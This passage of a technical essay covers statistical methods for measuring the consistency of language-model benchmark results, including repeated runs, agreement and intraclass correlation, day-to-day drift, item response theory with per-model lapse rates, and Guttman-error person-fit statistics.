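Estimating these coefficients also requires many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, so a model's standing depended heavily on the benchmark. But alternative analyses with five or six models gave *G* values of 0.58, 0.37 and 0, and all three intervals included 0. Comparing one model before and after training provides only two models, so *V*(model)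 is nearly useless. The interaction and the run-to-run residual are more informative because many tasks contribute to them.

### What one run per task hides

With one run per task, an evaluator can't separate the interaction from the run-to-run residual. For example, the base model has a *p* of 0.5 on each of the 40 medium tasks, while a hypothetical model always passes 20 of them and always fails the other 20. Both pass about 20 tasks in one run, so the results don't distinguish them. In a second run, the hypothetical model repeats all 40 outcomes, but the base model repeats only about 20. An engineer could investigate the hypothetical model's 20 stable weaknesses one by one, whereas the base model has none on these tasks because its failures vary from run to run.

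With one run per task, an evaluator would see only the sum of the last two rows in the table above, 0.152, and couldn't tell that just 0.017 of it is stable. Hardy and colleagues had the same problem even with 30,859 agent runs, because few runs repeated the same task with the same model and scaffold. They therefore had to combine the most specific interaction and the chance variation into one term.

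Repeated runs solve the problem in two steps. If a model passes *c* of *n* runs on a task, then

*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ *c*(*n* − *c*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

is an unbiased estimate for that task, and averaging it over all models and tasks gives *V*(run). With two runs, a task contributes 0.5 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they match. The evaluator then measures how far the observed pass rates scatter around what the model and task averages predict. After a standard correction for the number of models and tasks, this scatter estimates *V*(interaction) + *V*(run)/*n*, and subtracting the second term leaves the interaction. Two runs are the minimum, though they say little about any single task.

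The repeats also have to be new runs. Anand had the judging models score each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies, because an intermediate server had stored the first response and sent it again. These copies would have made *V*(run) zero and the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand detected the error because every response had an identification number.

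### Agreement between two runs

The simplest measure of consistency is agreement, the probability that two runs of a task have the same outcome. Both runs pass with probability *p*² and both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the base model, agreement is 0.82 on an easy task, 0.5 on a medium one and 1 on a hard one. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73. The table gives the same calculation for F and C and splits agreement into its two parts. The last column is the intraclass correlation, explained below.

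| Model | Both runs pass | Both runs fail | Agreement | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Agreement separates F from C, which accuracy couldn't do, but it makes C look worse than the base model. As with the average failure rate, the 20 hard tasks account for the whole difference between C and the base model. The base model always fails them, so its agreement on them is perfect. C passes them 60% of the time, so its agreement on them is only 0.52. Agreement therefore falls when a model goes from never solving a task to solving it most of the time.

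A model that fails every task has an agreement of 1. A real case comes close: Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, ran nine open models, all now old, with five random seeds on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. The smallest, Qwen2-7B, had low accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks but the highest consistency, with 95.8% and 92.5% of its pairs of answers identical. (They compared the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues compared only whether answers were correct, so a model that switches between two wrong answers counts as consistent in their study.)

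It is therefore better to report double passes and double failures separately. The share of double passes is pass^2. In C, the share of double failures drops from 0.30 to 0.14, while the share of tasks with mixed results rises from 0.27 to 0.37. In F, double failures drop only to 0.24, and mixed results fall to 0.17. The single agreement figure combines these different kinds of gain.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is another common remedy. For one model, it is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

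ICC = variance of *p* across tasks / [variance of *p* across tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*)]

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) equals Cohen's kappa, or agreement corrected for chance. If a model has a 2% chance of passing each task, two runs agree on 96% of tasks, but the ICC is 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement. For a model that always fails, the ICC is undefined because the results don't vary.

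Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed reporting the ICC next to accuracy. They ran models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. On the hardest level, GPT-4o reached 6.6% accuracy with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 reached 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. These figures imply that GPT-4o's runs agreed about 91% of the time and GPT-5's about 82%. GPT-4o's raw agreement is higher, despite its lower ICC, because it almost always failed.

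A real gain in accuracy can lower the ICC, so Mustahsan and colleagues are too strict when they conclude that a gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. C's gain of 12 points is real, yet its ICC falls from 0.45 to 0.15. The hard tasks rose from a *p* of 0 to near the average, so the tasks now differ less from one another. A low ICC can mean that a model is erratic, that the tasks are similar in difficulty, or both.

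### Stable outcomes on most tasks

In practice, models get the same result every time on most tasks. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether models can write correct input for particle physics software. Singh and Vempati ran ten models on their own computer, five times on each of 28 tasks. Of the 280 model–task pairs, 231 (82.5%) had the same outcome in all five runs.

Total scores varied even less. Each task also had a graded score from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of a model's mean score over its five runs was 0.013 on average. The number of passes had a standard deviation of about one task, and no model's best and worst runs differed by more than three passes. Yet models had an average of about five tasks each that they passed in some runs and failed in others.

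Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which reanalyzed the five-run programming results for 16 models that also supplied the pass^5 figures above. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Qwen-Turbo had the highest ICC, so here too a weak model was the most consistent. The runs used a low temperature of 0.3, and higher settings would probably give more mixed results.

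These percentages count tasks that a model fails in every run as well as tasks it passes in every run, so they don't measure how dependably it succeeds. In Singh and Vempati's tests, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B passed only 10 or 11 of the 28 tasks in each run.

Agreement and accuracy often change together, but one can change without the other. Wang and colleagues found significantly higher agreement through the API than through the chatbot in 16 of the 63 combinations. The largest gap was 18.4 points, for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where the API was also 19 points more accurate. When a model is nearly always right, any loss of accuracy tends to reduce agreement, so the gaps in agreement and accuracy are partly the same finding. But when Wang and colleagues added published versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests, agreement fell from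 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' level, while the accuracy gap hardly changed.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

A retest with the same prompt can't show whether success depends on the wording. Psychologists check this with parallel forms, which are different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies this idea to language models. For Lin, test–retest reliability requires stable results when the same prompt is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability requires them across prompts with the same meaning. Lin cites a finding that models' moral judgments changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)".

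Repeating a prompt and rewording it expose different failures. Suppose a model always passes a task in one wording and always fails it in another. Repeating either prompt gives perfect agreement, and only a comparison of the two reveals the problem. If *p* is 0.5 in both wordings, repeating either prompt is enough to reveal the inconsistency. An evaluator needs repeated runs of each wording to distinguish these cases, for the same reason that separating the interaction from chance takes more than one run per task.

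Rewording also matters for peak capability. A model that fails a task in a hundred runs of one prompt might pass it easily with another, which would show that the task was within its abilities. Singh and Vempati's repeated runs used one fixed prompt per task, so they can't show this effect, but another part of their study suggests how large it can be. They gave 42 models and model setups five requests in two forms. In the first, the model had to write the physics software's own commands. In the second, it filled in named fields, and an ordinary program wrote the commands. Passes rose from 21 to 159 out of 210 with the second form, and eleven of the 42 went from passing none of the requests to passing all five.

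These two versions aren't strict parallel forms. One has named fields that spell out what the answer must contain, and its grader was more tolerant of formatting errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the wording may vary but the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring must stay the same. Otherwise a change in the result might reflect a different task rather than a model's sensitivity to wording.

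By that standard, the prompts in *SCORE* aren't all parallel either, because only some ask for step-by-step reasoning. Nalbandyan and colleagues tried ten prompts on each benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. This range excludes one prompt, which demanded a single letter as the answer and sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring typical sensitivity to wording, but it removes the most important result for anyone interested in the worst case.

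Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured both sampling stability and perturbation stability in the same experiment. A model had to choose between a sure number of tokens (a made-up currency) and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, repeated each choice 50 times, and calculated the amount at which the model was indifferent. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of this amount when the prompt stays the same. Perturbation stability is how far the amount moves when details of the prompt change, such as the order of the options, the answer format or the wording. They wrote 37 versions of the prompt with the same information and 31 with an extra sentence that shouldn't matter.

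| Model | Same prompt repeated | Reworded, same information | Order of options changed | Answer format changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

All values are in tokens, and higher values mean less stability. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four by the paper's own numbers, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Changing the wording or the order of the options moved Opus 5's answer by about three times its standard deviation for a single prompt. The rewording column covers only the 80% of results that varied least, so a few wordings could have had a large effect even where the column shows zero.

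Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the other three models are so stable because they calculate the gamble's average payoff, which is 10 tokens however the question is worded. If so, the stability may not extend beyond this kind of question. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at its average payoff when it was worth $10, but at about 8% less when it was worth $10 million. Testing a model on many rewordings of one question gives little evidence about its behavior on other questions.

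### Changes from one day to the next

Most repeated runs take place within a few hours or days, but companies update models and the software around them after release. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift from such updates with about 100 short pass-or-fail tests, such as decoding a word or identifying a bird from a photo. It followed 16 models from August 17 to August 31, 2026, with at most one run per day.

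Scores varied slightly from day to day, but enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on August 17 and behind it on August 23 and 26. No model showed a consistent rise or fall. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take the fluctuations as a sign that models may improve and get worse after release.

Chance could produce the same pattern. The two GPT models averaged 73% and 72%. Suppose neither model ever changed, their true scores were one point apart, and each had a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests out of 100 and a fixed result on the other 90. The weaker model would still score higher on about a quarter of days. With one run per day, drift and chance are indistinguishable. Several runs per day would separate them, because runs on the same day differ only by chance.

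Drift in scores can still reflect a real change in the model. In an earlier trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seemed to fall within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. If an evaluator tests a base model in one month and its trained version in the next, a change in the service between the two dates can look like an effect of training. Alternating between the two versions over the same period largely avoids this.

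## What item response theory can and cannot separate

Agreement between runs shows how steady a model is, but it doesn't account for task difficulty. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical formulas developed for exams, does account for it. The formulas predict the chance of a correct answer from a respondent's ability and a task's properties. Evaluators estimate those properties from the results of many models. The standard formulas can't separate F from C, even though a failure on a task that nearly every model passes could count differently from a failure on one that nearly every model fails. An extension that gives each model its own lapse rate can partly separate them.

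### From one parameter to four

All the formulas use the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at *x* = 0. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch formula:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher.

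The two-parameter formula adds discrimination, *a*, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the task's discrimination, *a*, is 2, and 73% of the time if *a* is 1. Discrimination is high for tasks that stronger models nearly always pass and slightly weaker ones usually fail.

The three-parameter formula adds a lower asymptote, *c*, for guessing. On a question with four options, even a very weak model has about a 25% chance, so *c* is about 0.25. The four-parameter formula also adds an upper asymptote, *d*, which caps the success probability however great the ability:

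*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Pavlech and Martinková, in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, show that this is equivalent to a two-step process. The respondent first solves the task with probability σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). A respondent who solves it then gives the right answer with probability *d*, which allows for occasional slips, and one who doesn't solve it guesses right with probability *c*. Setting *d* to 1 gives the three-parameter formula, and setting *c* to 0 as well gives the two-parameter one.

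The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every θ and every *b* changes no prediction. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires fixed task difficulties, preferably estimated from other models, so that a shift in the scale isn't mistaken for a gain.

The formulas also assume that only one dimension of ability matters and that results are locally independent, meaning that once θ is known, the result on one task gives no further information about the result on another. A language model usually keeps no memory between tasks, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this isn't enough to guarantee local independence. If two tasks depend on an additional skill, such as knowing a particular programming library, success on one still makes success on the other more likely.

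### The same score gives the same ability

Suppose that results from many other models have put the difficulty of the easy tasks in the shared example at −2, the medium tasks at 0 and the hard tasks at 3. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if a model passes task *i* and 0 if it fails. Under the Rasch formula, the log-likelihood of a full set of results is

log *L* = θ Σᵢ *xᵢ* − Σᵢ *xᵢbᵢ* − Σᵢ log(1 + e^(θ − *bᵢ*))

The second term doesn't involve θ and the third doesn't involve the results, so the results affect the estimate of θ only through the first term, where they appear only as the total number of passes. The best estimate is the θ at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. With a fixed set of tasks, a Rasch ability is therefore accuracy on a different scale. A score of 56, the base model's average, gives an ability of about 0. F and C both score 68, so both get an ability of 0.86.

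The formula predicts that a model with θ = 0.86 will pass about 38 easy, 28 medium and 2 hard tasks. F's averages of 40, 28 and 0 are close to this, but C's averages of 36, 20 and 12 are not. The difference between F and C shows up as misfit and does not affect θ.

In the two-parameter formula, the weighted score Σᵢ *aᵢxᵢ* replaces the total, so F and C can get different ability estimates. Which model gets the higher estimate depends on the weights *aᵢ*, the tasks' discriminations. If the hard tasks have a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1, θ is 0.99 for F and 2.05 for C. If the hard tasks have a discrimination of 0.5 instead, θ is 0.82 for F and 0.34 for C. Discrimination depends on how sharply a task separates other models, and it doesn't distinguish succeeding more reliably on tasks a model could already do from succeeding on tasks it couldn't do before.

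*The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) uses a ten-question test as an example. Under the two-parameter formula, a student who answers only the five easier questions correctly has an estimated ability of 0.061. If the student also misses one of those five, the estimate drops to −0.755, whether the missed question is the hardest of them (difficulty 0) or one that almost anyone can answer (difficulty −4), because the five questions have equal discrimination.

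In all four formulas, the success probability on every task rises with θ or stays the same, so a model with higher ability should do at least as well on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes this for the Rasch and two-parameter formulas. But F does better than C on the easy and medium tasks and worse on the hard ones. No pair of θ values can produce that pattern, so estimating the parameters more precisely wouldn't help.

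### Easy tasks carry little information about ability

IRT also measures how much each task contributes to the estimate of θ. For the two-parameter formula, the Fisher information of a task is

*I*(θ) = *a*² *P*(1 − *P*)

The standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the information summed over all tasks. For a strong model with θ = 3 and tasks with *a* = 1, a task of difficulty 3 has *P* = 0.5 and provides 0.25 units of information. A task of difficulty −2 has *P* = 0.993 and provides 0.0066 units, about 1/38 as much.

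Easy tasks contribute little to the estimate of a strong model's θ because the formula already predicts that the model will pass them. That prediction assumes that the model never lapses. Measuring how often the model fails on easy work requires those tasks, and θ can have a small standard error even when that failure rate is poorly known.

The effect is strongest in adaptive tests, which choose tasks by how informative they are. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. It then tested checkpoints of six other models from different stages of pretraining. The method starts with an estimate of θ, picks the most informative question for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats, so stronger checkpoints get harder questions.

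The method works well for measuring general progress. With ten questions per benchmark, it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of choosing questions. A measure of fluctuation between successive versions, which reflects the test's steadiness rather than the models' consistency, fell from 28.3 to 10.7. But as a model gets stronger, the method stops selecting the easy questions that could reveal lapses. Hofmann and colleagues also left out post-trained models, so their results don't show how the method handles the gains that post-training produces.

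*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets easy tasks aside even more explicitly. It calls a task saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solved it. It then uses IRT to estimate each newer model's ability from only the remaining tasks, and tests whether anything in the saturated tasks can predict that ability. In the best method, a language model compared transcripts of two models solving a task. This method's squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones.

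The transcripts came only from correct solutions, so that passing or failing couldn't reveal the answer. This design suits a study of peak capability. But a new model that failed 5% of the saturated tasks would get the same ability estimate as one that failed none, since neither the estimate nor the transcripts include those failures.

When a strong respondent fails an easy task, the failure can distort θ. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by high-ability students in adaptive tests can lead to considerable underestimates of their ability, even after 45 questions. θ then understates the student's peak capability, and it still doesn't show how often the student fails easy tasks.

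### Upper asymptotes that belong to tasks

The four-parameter formula allows for slips, but its upper asymptote, *d*, is normally a property of the task and has the same value for every respondent. A low *d* means that even the strongest respondents often fail that task. It doesn't identify a respondent who slips more often than others.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, call this parameter feasibility. They used a neural network to estimate it, along with the other three task parameters, for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Only 12 models answered the questions, so the network had just 12 outcomes per question from which to estimate four parameters. Four of the 12 were weak models, included on purpose, whose answers provide little information about an upper asymptote. The network can draw on patterns across questions, but its estimate of any single question's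 feasibility is bound to be uncertain.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimated that the difficulty of the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. They conclude that the benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models, which are now old. But easy benchmarks are more useful for measuring failure floors, because when nearly every question is well within a model's ability, its remaining failures come mostly from lapses, stable weaknesses or faulty questions.

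*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for faulty questions by running 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. If a question's answer key is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from questions where stronger models did better, then held these abilities fixed. They fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and compared how well the two versions explained the results.

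Of the 200 questions with the strongest evidence for an upper asymptote of *d* = 0, 95% had wrong labels, judged against a consensus of strong models compiled by GPT-5.4. Finding wrong labels is a good use of the asymptote, but it treats a low value as a defect in the question. When *d* was free to vary, its estimate was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 questions in the fit. Strong models may still lapse on those questions, because with at most 114 outcomes per question, a true ceiling of 0.99 would often look the same as a ceiling of 1.

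Psychometricians have mainly used the upper asymptote to protect ability estimates from slips. In the ten-question example, Jian and colleagues also tried a four-parameter formula with *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.95 for every question. The student who answers the five easier questions correctly then has an estimated ability θ of −0.133. Missing the question of difficulty 0 lowers θ to −0.886, but missing the question of difficulty −4 lowers it only to −0.189, because under this formula a miss on such an easy question is probably a slip. The resulting θ is a better measure of what the student can do at best. But because *d* is the same for everyone, the formula doesn't estimate how often this student slips.

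This may not matter for exams. According to Jian and colleagues, Barton and Lord, who introduced the four-parameter formula in 1981, rescored four exams for thousands of students with *d* fixed at 0.99 or 0.98 and judged the changes in estimated ability too small to matter in practice. For a failure floor, though, the difference is large, because a *d* of 0.98 means a 2% failure rate, twice the 1% for a *d* of 0.99.

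### A lapse rate for each model

To describe a failure floor, *d* has to belong to the model. For model *s* and task *i*, the extended formula is

*Pₛᵢ* = *cᵢ* + (*dₛ* − *cᵢ*) σ(*aᵢ*(θₛ − *bᵢ*))

The lapse rate, 1 − *dₛ*, is the chance that the model fails a task it would otherwise have solved. With no guessing (*cᵢ* = 0), the formula multiplies the usual success probability by *dₛ*.

For example, suppose a model with θ = 3 and a lapse rate of 10% attempts 40 tasks of difficulty −2, 40 of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 3, all with *a* = 1. One kind of post-training removes its lapses and another raises its ability. The last row shows a weaker model that never lapses.

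| Model | *p* on easy tasks | *p* on medium tasks | *p* on hard tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (θ = 3, *d* = 0.9) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 79 |
| Lapses removed (θ = 3, *d* = 1) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 88 |
| Ability raised (θ = 5.1, *d* = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 88 |
| Weaker, no lapses (θ = 1.9, *d* = 1) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 79 |

Under the Rasch formula, the untrained model would have θ = 1.9, the same as the weaker model in the last row. Both trained versions would have θ = 3, so each would seem to have gained 1.1 units of ability. In the extended formula, the first kind of training changes only *d*, and the second changes only θ. One trained version also has a higher success rate on easy tasks and the other on hard ones, which the standard formulas do not allow.

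The separation is less clean for F and C. Suppose all the base model's failures on easy tasks are lapses, so its *d* is 0.9 and F's is 1. Removing the lapses would raise the base model's *p* on the medium tasks only from 0.5 to 0.56, but F reaches 0.7. Under the extended formula, the rest of the gain has to count as higher ability, although F solves no task that the base model never solved. This happens because the lapse rate covers only failures that are equally likely on every task within the model's reach, not failures that become more common as tasks get harder.

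C doesn't fit at all, because it passes hard tasks more often (0.6) than medium ones (0.5). If the tasks have equal discrimination, the success probability must fall as difficulty rises, whatever θ and *d* are. C has acquired a specific ability that the difficulty ranking doesn't predict.

### Lapses and slopes in psychology

Psychologists have long recognized that carelessness can vary between people, but few of their exam formulas measure that variation. Jian and colleagues credit Mislevy and Bock (1982) with a carelessness parameter for occasional errors, and cite later work in which the error probability depends on neither ability nor difficulty. In their own method, the tester sets this probability to a value between 0 and 0.03. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* describes the upper asymptote as free to vary across individuals, but its formula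 has a single *d* with no person index.

Lumsden proposed in 1977 to plot one person's chance of success against question difficulty and treat the slope of the curve as that person's reliability. A person with a steep curve passes almost everything below a certain difficulty and fails almost everything above it, while a person with a flat curve misses some easy questions and gets some hard ones right. In *Person Fit and Person Reliability* (1982), Bell estimated such slopes for 319 Australian school students on 40 reading questions. The slopes had a correlation of −0.84 with a measure of how badly each student's answers fitted the Rasch formula, so most of the misfit reflected differences in slope.

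A flat slope and a high lapse rate both produce failures on easy tasks, but only the failure rate from a flat slope approaches zero as tasks get easier. With θ = 3 and a slope of 0.5, a model passes 92% of tasks at difficulty −2 and 99.8% at difficulty −10. With a lapse rate of 10%, it passes at most 90%, however easy the tasks are. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* makes the same distinction for experiments on perception. It counts only errors that remain at the asymptote as lapses, because errors on the easiest stimuli tested could also come from low sensitivity.

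Experiments on perception are the closest precedent for giving each model its own lapse rate. Researchers fit a curve to one observer's judgments of many stimuli, so the upper asymptote describes that observer. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that a child who isn't paying attention can still guess right on a multiple-choice test, so with two options a lapse rate of 5% lowers the asymptote only to 97.5%. If a model guesses when it lapses, 1 − *d* likewise understates how often it lapses, but it still gives the failure rate that a user would see.

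### The data needed to estimate a lapse rate

A failure on a hard task could mean that the model lapsed or that the task was too hard for it. Only tasks far below the model's ability reveal the lapse rate directly. Perception researchers learned this through a dispute over curve fitting. Wichmann and Hill claimed in 2001 that letting the lapse rate vary during fitting gives essentially unbiased estimates of the other parameters, but Prins tried to replicate the result in 2012 and found systematic biases. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, warns that the data contain almost no information about the lapse rate if few trials are easy enough for near-ceiling performance.

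If the task parameters are known and outcomes are independent, one run of the 100 tasks by the untrained model in the table above gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the lapse rate and 0.51 for θ. An adaptive test might instead choose 100 tasks with half at difficulty 2 and half at difficulty 4. The standard error of the lapse rate would then rise to about 20 points, which makes the estimate useless, and that of θ would rise to 0.58. The case for concentrating on hard tasks depends on assuming that the model never lapses, in which case the standard error of θ would be 0.23 with the adaptive tasks and 0.38 with the original ones.

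One remedy is to include a fixed share of very easy tasks, which perception researchers call catch trials. Benchmark developers often exclude tasks that every model passes, because such tasks don't help to rank models. Before fitting their formula, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, mostly the correct one. That was reasonable for finding wrong labels, but correct answers to such questions are direct evidence of a low lapse rate.

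The easy tasks also need correct answer keys. If a model fails 2 of 40 easy tasks in one run, it may have a lapse rate of 5%, or the keys for those two tasks may be wrong. Repeated runs help distinguish these explanations, because lapses should fall on different tasks each time, while a wrong key produces the same failure repeatedly. Running each of the 100 original tasks ten times also reduces the standard error of the lapse rate from about 4 points to 1.3.

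Language models are better suited than students to this kind of estimate in one respect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that tests of people tend to have thousands of respondents, while evaluations of language models have far fewer respondents and many more tasks. Having few respondents makes the parameters of individual tasks hard to estimate, so the paper, which applies the two-parameter formula to safe and unsafe responses, adds assumptions to stabilize the estimates. But a parameter that belongs to a model can be estimated from hundreds or thousands of outcomes. Even so, the IRT studies of language models described here either assign the upper asymptote to the task or leave it out.

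### Repeated runs in an IRT formula

Most IRT studies of language models use a single pass-or-fail result for each task. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) proposes a two-parameter formula that also accepts the number of passes in several runs, or the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu assume that both kinds of data have the same expected value, σ(1.702 *aᵢ*(θₛ − *bᵢ*)), where 1.702 is a conventional scaling constant.

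The probability a model assigns to the correct option can give *p* without repeated runs. If a model must answer immediately with a letter and gives the correct letter a probability of 0.97, it will fail 3% of the time when the decoder samples from those probabilities. But these probabilities aren't directly available for models that reason before they answer, and many companies don't release them.

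Takayama and Shimizu stress that repeated runs of one model reduce noise but don't add respondents. A hundred runs of the same model can measure its success rate on a task closely, but they can't show how hard the task is for other models. Combining data from different sources is also risky. When Takayama and Shimizu merged MMLU results from two public leaderboards, abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures.

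Their formula fixes the upper asymptote at 1. If a model has a 3% chance of failing each easy question, the formula can account for those failures only through a lower θ or different task parameters. Counts of repeated runs could be used just as well in the extended formula with *dₛ* to estimate the lapse rate.

Averaging scores over repeated runs can remove evidence about the failure floor before any fitting begins. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 53 combinations of models and settings on 820 problems, usually with five runs each. It averaged each problem's graded scores over the runs and fitted a two-parameter formula to the averages. A model that scores 0.5 every time then looks the same as one that alternates between 0 and 1.

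Patel and colleagues also treated empty or cut-off answers as missing data. GPT 5.4 failed in this way 2.3% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, enough to push its raw average below that of the next setting down. With those failures excluded, the highest setting scored higher. Excluding them makes sense for measuring ability, because Patel and colleagues attribute them entirely to infrastructure. But users still get no usable answer in those cases, so the failure rate they experience should include them.

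### Abilities that differ between groups of tasks

C's gain on the hard tasks is partly a model-by-task interaction, which a single θ can't express. Luo and colleagues used a formula that includes such interactions, called the latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places models and tasks on a shared map and lowers the log-odds of success by the distance between them:

log(*Pₛᵢ* / (1 − *Pₛᵢ*)) = θₛ + βᵢ − distance(*s*, *i*)

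Here βᵢ is how easy task i is. Two models with the same ability can then succeed on different tasks, because each does better on tasks near it.

Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, versions of Llama-3-70B named OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug at logical deduction. These results suggest that a single dimension can be good enough for an overall ranking and still hide large differences between models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who included BBH among their benchmarks, had assumed that one dimension generally suffices for language models.

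However, an interaction isn't necessarily a difference in capability. On the map, the questions from a task about following directions formed two separate groups, 145 with the answer "No" and 105 with the answer "Yes". Some models did better when a particular answer was correct. Luo and colleagues added a term for this tendency and recalculated the scores without its contribution. Two models whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. Across four benchmarks, questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the evaluator scored option letters than when it scored the full text of the options.

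If a model starts to pass a group of questions after post-training that it used to fail, it may have learned to solve them, or it may have become more inclined to answer "Yes". Checking whether the newly passed questions share an answer or a format helps to distinguish these explanations.

A simpler approach is to estimate a separate ability for each group of tasks. Land and Bikel did this for 32 subsets of their questions while holding the task parameters fixed. Reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability above their own average on tests of which answer people prefer, and below it by a similar amount on factual questions. For C, an evaluator could estimate one ability from the easy and medium tasks and another from the hard tasks, and only the hard-task ability would rise.

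This requires knowing in advance which tasks belong together. The map can find groups without that knowledge, but with one outcome per question it can only detect patterns that many questions or models share. If C is the only model that has learned to solve those 20 hard tasks, the other models' results give little reason to group the tasks.

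## Person-fit statistics and failures on easy tasks

F and C have the same accuracy and the same Rasch ability, but they fail on different tasks. In general, a model that can do hard tasks should rarely fail easy ones. Person-fit statistics measure how far one respondent's results depart from that pattern. Testing companies use them to look for cheating, and survey researchers use them to find careless respondents. In the shared example, the largest misfit comes from a new capability, even though these statistics seem well suited to finding an unreliable model.

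### Guttman errors

The simplest person-fit statistic counts Guttman errors, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. A Guttman error is a pair of tasks in which the respondent fails the easier one and passes the harder one. With *xᵢ* = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the count is

*G* = Σ (1 − *xᵢ*) *xⱼ*, over all pairs in which task *i* is easier than task *j*

Suppose a respondent attempts six tasks in order from easiest to hardest. The results 111000 contain no Guttman errors. The results 111001 contain two, because the respondent passes the hardest task after failing two easier ones. *TopicResponse* (2016) uses this second pattern to illustrate a lucky guess.

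In the shared example, only pairs of tasks from different difficulty tiers count. If outcomes are independent, the expected number of errors between two tiers is the average number of failures in the easier tier times the average number of passes in the harder one.

| Model | Easy failed, medium passed | Easy failed, hard passed | Medium failed, hard passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
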